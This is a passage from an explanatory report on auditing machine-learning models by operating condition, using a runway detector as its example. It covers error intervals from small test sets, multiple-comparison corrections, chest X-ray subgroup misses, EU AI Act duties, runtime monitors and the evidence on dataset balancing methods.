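False alarms also increase with the number of categories an audit examines. If a team tests all 1,500 pairwise cells for unusually high error at the usual 5% significance level, about 75 will be flagged by chance, even if the model is equally accurate everywhere. The team should therefore confirm each suspected weakness on new examples. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* does part of this by forming its groups on one set of images and applying them to another.

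A confirmed weakness may still have several explanations. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a public benchmark of 886 test settings in which the weak categories have few examples, a misleading correlation, or wrong labels.

### From a gap to its cause

The collection records are most useful at this stage. Cappi and colleagues traced several irregularities in LARD to particular causes:

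| Irregularity | Cause |
|---|---|
| No night or bad weather in the simulated images | Google Earth Studio could not produce them |
| Few runways near the top or bottom of the image | The limits on pitch, and a watermark that users have to crop out |
| Runways in real images slightly too low and too far right | Apparently the position of the cameras in the cockpit |
| No distances for the real images | The videos did not include them |

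The shortage of runways near the top and bottom may need no correction, because the pitch limits are part of the domain. The offset in the real images is a fault, because the finished system's camera will be in the nose, not the cockpit. A few flights with a camera in the nose would correct it, but thousands more simulated images would not. The missing distances are a fault in the records, which a team could avoid in future by saving the aircraft's position with the video.

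### Conditions that an audit cannot count

An audit can count only the conditions that someone recorded or that the representation of the data captures. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that early methods for finding categories where a model performs poorly relied on recorded attributes, which may not include the one that matters. Embeddings reduce the dependence on recorded attributes, but they capture only the differences that their network has learned to represent.

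Suppose an airport replaces its runway lamps with LEDs, which can flicker on camera invisibly to people. LARD's six parameters don't include the type of lamp, and a network trained on ordinary photographs may not distinguish LEDs from older lamps. A dataset with no LED-lit runways could then fill every pairwise cell, show no unusual distances and produce no cluster of errors. The developers would learn of the gap only from someone who knows about runway lighting, or from a night flight to such an airport.

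## How should errors be reported for each condition?

Developers should report a separate error rate and number of tests for each operating condition. No errors in 30 tests and no errors in 3,000 both give a rate of 0%, but the first result is compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%, and the second with a rate of at most about 0.1%.

### A sample report

The table is a report for an imaginary runway detector, with invented figures. An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or reports something else as a runway.

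| Condition | Share of training data | Expected share of use | Test images | Errors | Error rate (95% interval) | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 90% | 70% | 2,000 | 20 | 1% (0.6–1.5%) | Misses at long range |
| Day, rain | 7% | 15% | 300 | 12 | 4% (2–7%) | Misses beyond 2 nautical miles |
| Day, snow | 0.5% | 3% | 30 | 0 | 0% (0–10%) | – |
| Night, clear | 2.5% | 10% | 150 | 18 | 12% (8–18%) | Lit road reported as runway |
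| Night, rain | 0% | 2% | 0 | – | Untested | – |

The rows should come from the operational design domain, because a table based on the test set would omit the last row. The two columns of shares show where the training data and the expected use differ most. Clear nights, for example, are four times as common in expected use as in training. Developers would have to estimate the expected shares from flight and weather records.

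The last column is there because errors differ in their consequences. Missing a runway leaves the aircraft without guidance from the camera, while mistaking a road for a runway may guide the aircraft towards the road. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about skin cancer. A plain accuracy score gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm over a harmless mole, which few doctors would accept.

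The number of tests matters most when a row looks good. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits for clinical models, lists three possible explanations for a clean result: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything. Readers of an audit that reports only "no disparity found" cannot tell which explanation applies.

### How many tests are enough?

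If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent tests without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 30 error-free tests, the upper limit on the error rate is 9.5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 error-free tests, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single error raises the number of tests needed for 1% to 473. The snow row in the sample report therefore needs about 270 more images to show a rate below 1%, even if the detector gets all of them right.

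These figures assume that the tests are independent, and images from the same landing are not. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, split a collection of runway images by runway instead of by image, because images of the same runway were too similar. If each landing supplies *m* images and the errors within a landing have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* images are worth roughly

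*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 images from ten landings are worth about 19. If the detector made no errors on them, the upper limit would be about 14%, not 1%. A report should therefore give the number of landings or runways as well as the number of images.

### The worst of many categories

When a report has many small categories, the worst one will look bad by chance. Suppose a detector has a true error rate of 5% in each of 50 categories, and its developers test 100 images in each. About three times in four, at least one category will show an error rate of 10% or more. With only 20 images per category, the worst category will almost always show an error rate of at least 15%.

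The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of categories. For 50 categories, the usual 5% risk becomes 0.1%. A category with 100 images then needs 14 errors, instead of 10, to stand out from the 5% background error rate.

The correction lowers the test's power, which is its probability of detecting a real difference. If one category has a true error rate of 10%, twice that of the others, the uncorrected test will flag it 55% of the time and the corrected test only 12%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends that audits report their power and any correction for multiple comparisons alongside the estimates. In its clinical example, the strongest signal with adequate power came from the broad group of patients with cardiac diagnoses, and results for smaller groups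 within it were less certain.

Developers should test each category that seems weak on new images to confirm the result, as they should after an audit. With 500 new images from the category with the 10% error rate, they would detect the difference about 99% of the time. If they can't get new images, they can adjust each category's error rate towards the average, adjusting it more when the category has fewer tests. This usually makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it can hide a small category that is much worse than the rest.

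### Average, exposure-weighted and worst-category error

The exposure-weighted error is calculated like the average error, but it weights each category by its expected share of use instead of its share of the test set. In the sample report, the four tested conditions contribute 2.5 percentage points. Rain at night contributes between 0 and 2 points, because nobody knows its error rate.

| Summary | Sample report | Decision it serves |
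|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.0% | Which of two versions does better on the same test images |
| Exposure-weighted error | 2.5–4.5% | How many failures to plan for in service |
| Worst-category error | 12% or more | Whether to allow the system in every condition |

The average error depends on the mix of test images, so it's a reasonable way to compare two versions of a system only if both are tested on the same images. Even then, it can favour the version that does worse at night.

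The exposure-weighted error is the right figure for a fleet manager, who can expect between 250 and 450 errors in 10,000 images. It has to be recalculated for each place of use. The worst-category error does not depend on how common a condition is. It suits decisions about safety limits, because a pilot landing at night does not benefit from the detector's accuracy by day.

### Who gets missed on chest X-rays?

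A medical study shows how much an error report can change when it is based on decisions rather than scores. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines models that score a chest X-ray for each of several findings. A doctor sees an alert only if the score for a finding exceeds a threshold.

The test set from VinDr-CXR, one of the study's two collections, has 1,500 images but only 56 positive cases of its five rarest findings. Calcification has 19 cases and atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) has three. With three cases, the miss rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so it is a poor measure of how well a model detects the condition.

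Next they measured how well each model ranked images with a finding above those without. Finally, they applied thresholds and counted the missed cases. The table shows the results for six versions of the same network. The ranking score is the average precision over all findings, out of 100, and the other columns give the percentage of rare cases missed.

| Version | Ranking score | Missed, overall | Missed, worst sex | Missed, worst age group |
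|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.1 | 66.5% | 70.5% | 82.2% |
| Asymmetric loss | 61.6 | 55.1% | 55.7% | 54.9% |
| Asymmetric loss, weighted by finding | 58.8 | 61.4% | 61.3% | 75.6% |
| Training aimed at the worst group | 64.8 | 54.0% | 61.6% | 55.4% |
| Asymmetric loss, weighted by finding and patient group | 63.5 | 47.1% | 50.7% | 63.3% |
| Same model, new thresholds for rare findings | 63.5 | 26.9% | 15.7% | 13.3% |

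(Asymmetric loss reduces the influence of the many easy images that do not have the finding.)

The fifth and sixth versions give each image the same scores as each other, so their ranking scores are identical. They differ only in their thresholds, yet the share of missed cases falls from 47.1% in the fifth to 26.9% in the sixth. The first five versions used thresholds that balanced misses against false alarms for all patients together. For the sixth, Pham and colleagues set each rare finding's threshold to catch as many cases as possible in the worst-served group, provided that at least 5% of alerts were correct on the data used to choose thresholds.

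A remedy can also lower the overall miss rate but leave one group worse off. Compared with asymmetric loss alone, weighting by finding and patient group reduced the overall miss rate from 55.1% to 47.1%, but the rate in the worst age group rose from 54.9% to 63.3%. That rise is uncertain because there were few cases, but the overall rate can fall even when a small group doesn't benefit. Suppose a finding has 20 cases, 16 in middle-aged patients and 4 in older ones. If a remedy raises the number of detected cases from 6 to 14, all in middle-aged patients, the overall miss rate falls from 70% to 30% even though the model still misses every case in older patients.

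The new thresholds produced many more false alarms. Alerts for rare findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 images, although there were only 3.7 rare findings per 100 images. With a stricter requirement that 10% of alerts be correct, there were 18.2 alerts per 100 images and the model missed 31.3% of cases. Reporting the miss rate without the alert rate would favour a model that raises the alarm too often, which is the same problem as the forecaster's dilemma.

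Results on the second collection, MIMIC-CXR, were less encouraging but more precise, since its test set has 78,946 images and 2,889 rare cases. As in the first collection, new thresholds reduced misses. The overall miss rate fell from 86.6% to 74.1%, and the rate in the worst age group fell from 98.3% to 87.3%. But the model still missed most rare cases, and alerts tripled from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 images.

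Missing patient data limits the group results. In the VinDr-CXR test set, only 49% of images have a usable record of the patient's sex, and 69% have no recorded age. If rare cases lack an age as often as other images do, the age comparison depends on about 17 cases spread over several age groups and five findings. The 95% interval for the 13.3% figure runs from 0% to 50%. The missing records may explain why the "worst" groups in the last row have lower miss rates than patients overall, since patients with no recorded age or sex belong to none of the groups. VinDr-CXR has no data on race or insurance, so nobody can use it to check for differences between those groups. MIMIC-CXR has such data, and the new thresholds still missed 88.0% of rare cases in the worst-served racial group.

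### Do developers publish such reports?

Reporting by category became prominent with *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces by gender. The highest error rate among the programs was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. In 2019, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* proposed that developers publish a standard document with each model. The card covers the model's origin, suggested uses, limitations and evaluation, according to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024). The original format recommends results for each subgroup but does not require them, according to *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026), which proposes a "Fairness Card" that would require them.

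In practice, many cards contain much less. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) collected the cards for all 55,280 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in July 2022. Only 21,902 of the cards had any content. In a random sample of 378, developers seldom documented metrics, caveats or recommendations. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, found that evaluation sections tended to give scores for whole test sets. It contrasts this with clinical trials, for which the US Food and Drug Administration requires results by sex, race and age.

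These studies suggest that developers rarely publish error breakdowns by condition, but they do not give the share who do. They cover a public site where anyone can upload a model, and aircraft or medical manufacturers may keep better records privately. The problem probably persists, since *KAISEN* still describes subgroup analysis in clinical evaluation as inconsistent.

### What the EU AI Act requires

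The EU's AI Act will require some of this information for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as education and law enforcement, and AI in certain products that already need an independent safety assessment.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

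The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the expected accuracy, the metrics used, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. The wording is less demanding about weather, so a manufacturer could arguably comply by stating that fog reduces accuracy, without giving the error rate in fog.

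Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that developers must justify their choice of metrics in the technical documentation and state the expected accuracy there, both overall and for relevant groups. They expect the European standard on accuracy, now in preparation, to describe procedures and let developers choose acceptable error rates.

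None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the regulation, future EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account.

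### From a poor result to a limit on use

A report is useful only if people change how they use the system when a condition has poor results or hasn't been tested. Developers can exclude the condition from the operational design domain, collect more data, or add a runtime monitor. The monitor checks the system while it operates and, when it detects a problem, switches to a fallback such as another sensor or a human pilot.

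In the sample report, rain at night should stay outside the domain until someone tests it. Snow needs more test images before anyone can decide whether to include it. For rain by day, the last column allows a narrower limit. If the detector misses runways mainly beyond two nautical miles, the aircraft can rely on another sensor until it is closer.

An exclusion works only if the system or its operator can recognise the condition. Time and position are enough to identify night, but recognising fog requires a visibility report or a sensor. The fallback must also work in the condition that triggers it, since a pilot who has to take over in thick fog, for example, may not be able to see the runway.

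### How well do runtime monitors work?

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a runway detector that they had trained on simulated images from LARD. The first checked the aircraft's position and angles against the six ranges that Cappi and colleagues had defined for the landing approach. The second measured four properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with the training data. The third compared the network's internal values with those recorded when the detector had been right.

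The detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images of runways it had not trained on. The standard was strict, counting an image as wrong unless the predicted outline closely overlapped the true one. The table converts the published results into percentages of the wrong and correct outputs.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
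|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angles | 23% | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network values | 20% | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

On these images, the first two monitors were hardly better at finding errors than rejecting a fifth of the images at random. This comparison somewhat understates the usefulness of the position monitor, which is meant to enforce the limits of the domain, because the detector happened to be right on most images outside those limits. The monitor based on network values was the most selective. Together, the three monitors caught almost half the errors, but they also rejected so many correct outputs that the error rate on the remaining images fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

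Each monitor catches errors that the others miss, so Dario and colleagues see the combined result as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But unrelated monitors that rejected images partly at random would also catch some of each other's missed errors. Three such monitors with the same individual rates would together catch about 51% of the errors.

The image monitor did much better when the researchers degraded the images. The table gives its results per 100 images.

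| Change to the images | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 8.9 | 15.3 | 31.1 |
| Heavy fog | 28.1 | 1.2 | 66.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 6.0 | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 |

In heavy fog the monitor rejected about 95% of images, and in heavy noise it rejected all of them. It therefore worked well for excluding those conditions automatically, but not for separating good outputs from bad ones within them. It missed most errors in light fog and medium frosted blur because those conditions changed its four measurements too little. By contrast, the monitor based on network values missed most errors in heavy noise. The detector was wrong on 81.6 of every 100 images there, and this monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 errors.

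Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems. In their tests, each image was judged separately, but a landing produces many images in a row. A system that switched to its fallback only after several rejections might raise fewer false alarms but would react later.

These results suggest that a monitor would do little to lower the sample detector's 12% error rate on clear nights. If the three monitors performed as they did on the ordinary test images, they would reject about 40% of the night images and leave an error rate of about 10% on the rest. To lower the error rate on accepted images to 1% while rejecting only 10% of correct outputs, a monitor would have to catch about 93% of the errors. Until a monitor can do that, the developers would do better to exclude night landings or collect more night images.

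## Does balancing the dataset close the gap?

Balancing can close much of the gap when a model relies on a cue that works only in common conditions. It does little when the model already handles rare and common conditions the same way, and it cannot supply a condition that is missing from the data. To balance a dataset, developers change the examples or how much each one counts in training.

### Collecting, repeating and discarding examples

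Collecting more rare cases is the most direct method, and the only one described here that adds information. A team sets a target share of the dataset for each category and records new examples until it reaches those targets.

The other methods reuse existing data. Oversampling draws the rare examples more often. If a dataset has 9,800 common examples and 200 rare ones, drawing equally from both categories uses each rare example 49 times as often as each common one. Undersampling keeps all 200 rare examples, picks 200 common ones at random and discards the other 9,600.

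Both methods depend on choosing the right categories. In the earlier dataset, 90% of the trucks but 10% of the cars were in snow. The dataset had equal numbers of snow and dry images, yet a model could still use snow as a sign of a truck. To remove this correlation, developers have to equalise the number of images in four categories: trucks in snow, cars in snow, trucks on dry roads and cars on dry roads.

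### Weights and effective sample size

Reweighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss by a weight. If category *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the data and should count as a share *qᵢ*, the weight of each of its examples is

*wᵢ* = *qᵢ*/*pᵢ*

This is the same correction that importance sampling applies to simulated failures. To make the two categories above count equally, each common example gets a weight of 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51, and each rare one gets 0.5/0.02, or 25. Half the total weight then rests on 200 examples, so chance features of those examples have more influence. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision:

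effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 10,000² / (9,800 × 0.51² + 200 × 25²) ≈ 784

If examples vary by the same amount in both categories, a weighted average over all 10,000 that counts the categories equally is only as precise as a plain average over 784 examples. Adding more common examples would hardly help, because that number can't exceed 800, four times the 200 rare examples. Adding another 200 rare examples would roughly double it.

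Smaller weights cost much less precision:

| Rare category counts as | Weight of a rare example | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 7,540 |
| 20% | 10 | 3,770 |
| 50% | 25 | 784 |

Measured by effective sample size, reweighting uses the data better than undersampling, which leaves only 400 examples. But effective sample size describes the precision of an average, and a model's accuracy can follow a different pattern.

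### Why large networks can ignore the weights

Weights matter when a model can reduce its error on some examples only by increasing it on others, as in the two-slope example. A large network may fit every training example exactly, in which case a weight of 25 has no effect because the error it multiplies is zero.

Classifiers are slightly more complicated, because their usual loss approaches zero without reaching it. Suppose a monitor uses a threshold to sort sensor readings into normal (common) and faulty (rare). The highest normal reading in the training data is 2 and the lowest faulty one is 6, so any threshold in between fits all the data. Each faulty reading has 49 times the weight of a normal one. If *s* is how steeply the monitor's confidence rises on either side of the threshold, the threshold with the lowest loss is roughly

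*t* = 4 − ln(49)/(2*s*)

At *s* = 5, the weights lower the threshold to 3.6, so the monitor can catch more unusual faults. But training keeps increasing *s*, because greater confidence lowers the loss on readings that the monitor already sorts correctly. At *s* = 50 the threshold is 3.96, and as *s* grows it approaches 4, the same midpoint as without weights.

Undersampling avoids this problem because it changes which examples the model must fit. Discarding 98% of the normal readings will probably remove the one at 2. If the highest remaining reading is 0, the midpoint moves to 3. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, discarding data lowers the worst-category error of classifiers that settle on such midpoints if the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. The most extreme example in a large category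 then tends to lie much further out than the most extreme one in a small category.

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tested whether importance weights affect real networks. The networks were trained to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one animal by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to how often a network predicted "dog".

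Networks trained with different importance weights agreed on 82% of test images, while networks that differed only in their random seed agreed on 78%. The first figure compares majority votes of nine networks, which raises agreement, but there is no evidence here that the weights mattered more than the seed. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and stops *s* from growing indefinitely, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the same fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

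### Raising the weight of the worst category

Reweighting fixes the weights in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes them during training. Its aim is to minimise the highest of the category losses, max(*L₁*, *L₂*, …, *Lₙ*), instead of their average. The training program repeats three steps:

1. Measure the model's current loss in each category.
2. Shift weight towards the categories with the highest losses.
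3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on three datasets. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the model sorts photographs of celebrities by hair colour, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading cue. The table shows test accuracy in the worst category.

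| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until it fits the data | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, until it fits the data | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

The models in the first two rows correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples even in their worst category, so group DRO had little to correct. It still helped on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA. Stopping training early left some training errors, and group DRO then kept them from concentrating in the rare categories. Group DRO with early stopping had an average accuracy one to four points lower than the model in the first row.

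Group DRO can also waste training on a category where no model could do better. If fog hides the runway completely, the loss in fog stays high however much weight those examples get, and the algorithm keeps moving weight away from conditions where training could help.

### Retraining only the last layer

The early layers of a network turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer combines those features into an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network that relies on a misleading cue may still have learned the right features. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images of the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background. The table again shows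 accuracy in the worst category.

| Training images with a matching background | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row had trained on no waterbirds on land, yet it recognised birds almost as well as the others once the background was gone. This suggests the following method:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the data.
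2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Retrain the last layer on a small balanced set of examples that the network has not trained on.

The third step takes little compute because it fits only a simple classifier. However, it requires setting aside enough balanced data, and it can use only the features that reach the last layer. All the networks in the table had first trained on a large general image collection, from which they probably learned much about birds. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report better results when using features from every layer, because networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer.

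### The evidence for simple balancing

Simple balancing owes its reputation to a comparison by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They used the three datasets above and CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or harmless. They tuned every method with the same search over 50 combinations of training settings. The last column, calculated from the published results, leaves out MultiNLI.

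| Method | Worst-category accuracy, four datasets | Without MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| Oversampling | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Undersampling | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 81.3% |

Undersampling nearly matched group DRO overall and slightly beat it on the other three datasets, even though it discarded most of the data. A pass through the training data took about 5 minutes with undersampling and 39 with group DRO. With only weak regularisation, undersampling lost 1.5 points, while oversampling lost 12 and group DRO lost 10.3. We would expect this pattern if weighting the training data has no effect on large networks.

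On MultiNLI, group DRO scored 78.0% and undersampling 68.9%. Undersampling the six categories to equal size left only 9,126 of the 206,175 training examples. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading words appear in too few sentences to make removing them worth losing that much data.

Labeling the conditions in the validation data, which developers use to choose settings, mattered more than balancing. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-category accuracy, worst-category accuracy fell by 10.4 points with undersampling and 15.6 with ordinary training, whereas balancing had gained only about five points. The way settings were chosen probably also explains why ordinary training scored 79.7% on CelebA in their study but 41.1% in the earlier one, where the models trained until they fitted the data.

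*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made a much larger comparison, training more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. It also tested balancing separately for the last layer and the earlier layers. The table shows the change in worst-category accuracy, in percentage points, for datasets with different problems.

| Main problem in the data | Last layer balanced | Earlier layers balanced |
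|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Some answers rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Some conditions rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Some conditions absent | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The third row is weaker evidence against balancing than it appears, because in the paper's default setting the algorithms had no labels for the conditions and could balance only the classes. Having equal numbers of trucks and cars, for example, does not correct a shortage of examples with snow. The last row is a fairer warning, because rebalancing the existing examples could not have supplied the missing ones.

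Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-category accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that for at least one kind of answer, a larger share were false alarms. The new thresholds in the chest X-ray study had a similar drawback.

### Categories that do not respond

Averages over many datasets can hide large differences between categories. Alloula and colleagues measured these differences by varying one category's share from 0 to 100% in 11 steps while keeping the total number of examples fixed. For each mixture, they retrained the last layer of a model that had first been trained on a random part of the data.

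Across chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments, the fitted slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means accuracy in a category rises by about 14 percentage points as its share of the training data goes from 0 to 100%. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the final training included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the final training left that source out.

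Categories that were scarce in the first round of training did not consistently gain more from a larger share of the data, and neither did categories on which the first model performed poorly. For example, X-rays of patients with support devices made up less than a fifth of the original data, but adding more of them did not reduce the model's loss on them.

Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis instead. According to this hypothesis, a category's share matters when the network's embeddings of that category (its latent representations) differ from those of other examples with the same right answer. They measure the difference by the total variation distance,

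TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*S*) − *Q*(*S*)|

where *P* and *Q* are the distributions of representations in the two categories and *S* can be any set of representations. (Strictly, it is the smallest number that these differences never exceed.) The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the experiment with coloured digits, it was 0.17 between digits above and below five, about twice the distance between red and green digits.

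Their theorem covers two last layers trained on different mixtures but fed by the same frozen network. If the distance between the categories is at most *ε* for each right answer, then

change in accuracy in a category ≤ 2*ε* + change in overall accuracy

When the representations barely differ, any last layer's accuracy in one category must be within *ε* of its overall accuracy. Applying this to both last layers gives the 2*ε*. This step requires the categories to have the same mix of right answers, or an accuracy score that averages over the answers, as in the experiments. With *ε* = 0.02 and a one-point change in overall accuracy, a new mixture can change the accuracy in a category by at most five points.

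The theorem proves only part of the hypothesis. It shows that a category's share has a limited effect when separation is low, but the share might still have no effect when separation is high. For the digits, the 2*ε* term alone is 34 points, so the limit rules out very little. Low separation also does not imply good accuracy, since a model can be equally bad in both categories.

In the experiments, separation and sensitivity were correlated in all the datasets, including when Alloula and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch. When they forced a network to reduce the separation by about 13%, the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. This suggests a causal link, but it is only weak evidence because the original slope was so small. In two large chest X-ray models, balancing by imaging procedure or view raised accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by sex or race did little.

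Image-related differences, such as the X-ray view, generally separated the categories more than patients' characteristics did. Operating conditions such as camera type and viewing angle are also image-related, so balancing them may be more worthwhile than balancing age groups was on the X-rays.

### More patients from other hospitals

Extra examples of a rare category often come from a different source from the original data. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital and tested them on 400 more from the same hospital, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital to the training data. They found no statistically significant relationship between the change in an ethnic group's share of the training data and the change in accuracy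 for that group.

Adding only patients from the group of interest did not reliably help either. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital improved results overall and for White and Black patients but worsened them for patients recorded as "Other".

The study is weak evidence about balancing itself, because the share and the source of the data changed together. The tests for small groups were also imprecise, since a group that makes up a tenth of the 400 test patients has only 40 people. The study is more convincing as a warning about practice, because a team with no night images from its own aircraft may have to borrow some from another operator, whose camera and airports will differ too.

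Tan and colleagues found that accuracy depended more clearly on the gap between how often a model predicted the outcome in a group and how often the outcome occurred there. Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If a model predicts the outcome for 25% of a group and only 10% have it, at least 15% of its predictions must be wrong. The best results came from both adding data and recalibrating the model's probabilities.

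### Does the best mixture have to be equal?

Even where the mixture matters, equal shares may be unnecessary. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simple mathematical model. Each image has two features, such as the bird and the background, and each feature varies around its typical value in a bell curve. A linear classifier learns the best rule for its training mixture and is then tested on equal numbers of images from all four combinations of bird and background.

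The table shows results calculated from this model, using the paper's main settings, as the background predicts the bird more reliably. The usual combinations are those in which the background matches the bird.

| Usual : unusual in training | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, unusual | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 65 : 35 | 94.0% | 89.6% | 91.8% |
| 80 : 20 | 95.6% | 85.3% | 90.4% |
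| 95 : 5 | 97.3% | 70.9% | 84.1% |

With equal shares, the background carries no information about the class, so the classifier ignores it. Average accuracy hardly changes near that point. Pan and colleagues calculated it for a grid of mixtures, and every mixture in the best tenth scored at least 91.8%, compared with 92.1% for equal shares. At 65:35, the average is only 0.3 points lower than with equal shares, but accuracy on the unusual combinations is 2.5 points lower.

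They then trained real networks on 343 mixtures of each of four datasets, three image and one text. Many unequal mixtures matched the balanced one, and some beat it. The matches are more reliable evidence than the wins, because among 343 mixtures a few will score higher by chance, as unfamiliar designs did in the optimiser example.

Pan and colleagues also used their model to calculate which categories to add to a given dataset. In one test, oversampling to equal shares barely changed accuracy in the worst category, from 37.6% to 36.6%, while oversampling to the calculated, unequal shares raised it to 54.1%. They had chosen the starting mixture because their model predicted a difference there, so the typical gain is probably smaller. Their figures for undersampling to equal shares cannot be right, because the accuracy reported for the worst category (83.7%) is higher than the average across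 all categories (77.7%).

### When balancing helps

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the datasets had different faults. Balancing helped most when the data contained a misleading cue and the network had already learned the right features. On Waterbirds, the network could already recognise the birds, so balancing only had to stop it from relying on the background.

When the model cannot fit both conditions, balancing the dataset reduces error on the rare condition but increases it on the common one, as in the two-slope example. In the table above, going from 95:5 to equal shares raises accuracy on the unusual combinations by 21 points and lowers it on the usual ones by 5. If real use is also 95:5, overall accuracy falls from 96.0% to 92.1%.

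Increasing a group's share of the dataset does little when the model can apply what it learned from other groups, as with the older patients. The scaling law that Rolf and colleagues fitted to book reviews gave a similar result. When a group has too few examples, weighting them more heavily adds no new ones, and a large network may memorise the 200 it has.

No balancing method can add a condition that is missing from the dataset. The weight *q*/*p* is undefined when *p* is zero, and oversampling has no examples to repeat. Undersampling every category to the size of the smallest would discard the whole dataset, because the smallest is empty. The network that had never trained on waterbirds on land is only a partial exception. It had trained on waterbirds and on land separately, but retraining its last layer would still require some images of waterbirds on land. Simulated images might provide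 those if they are realistic enough.

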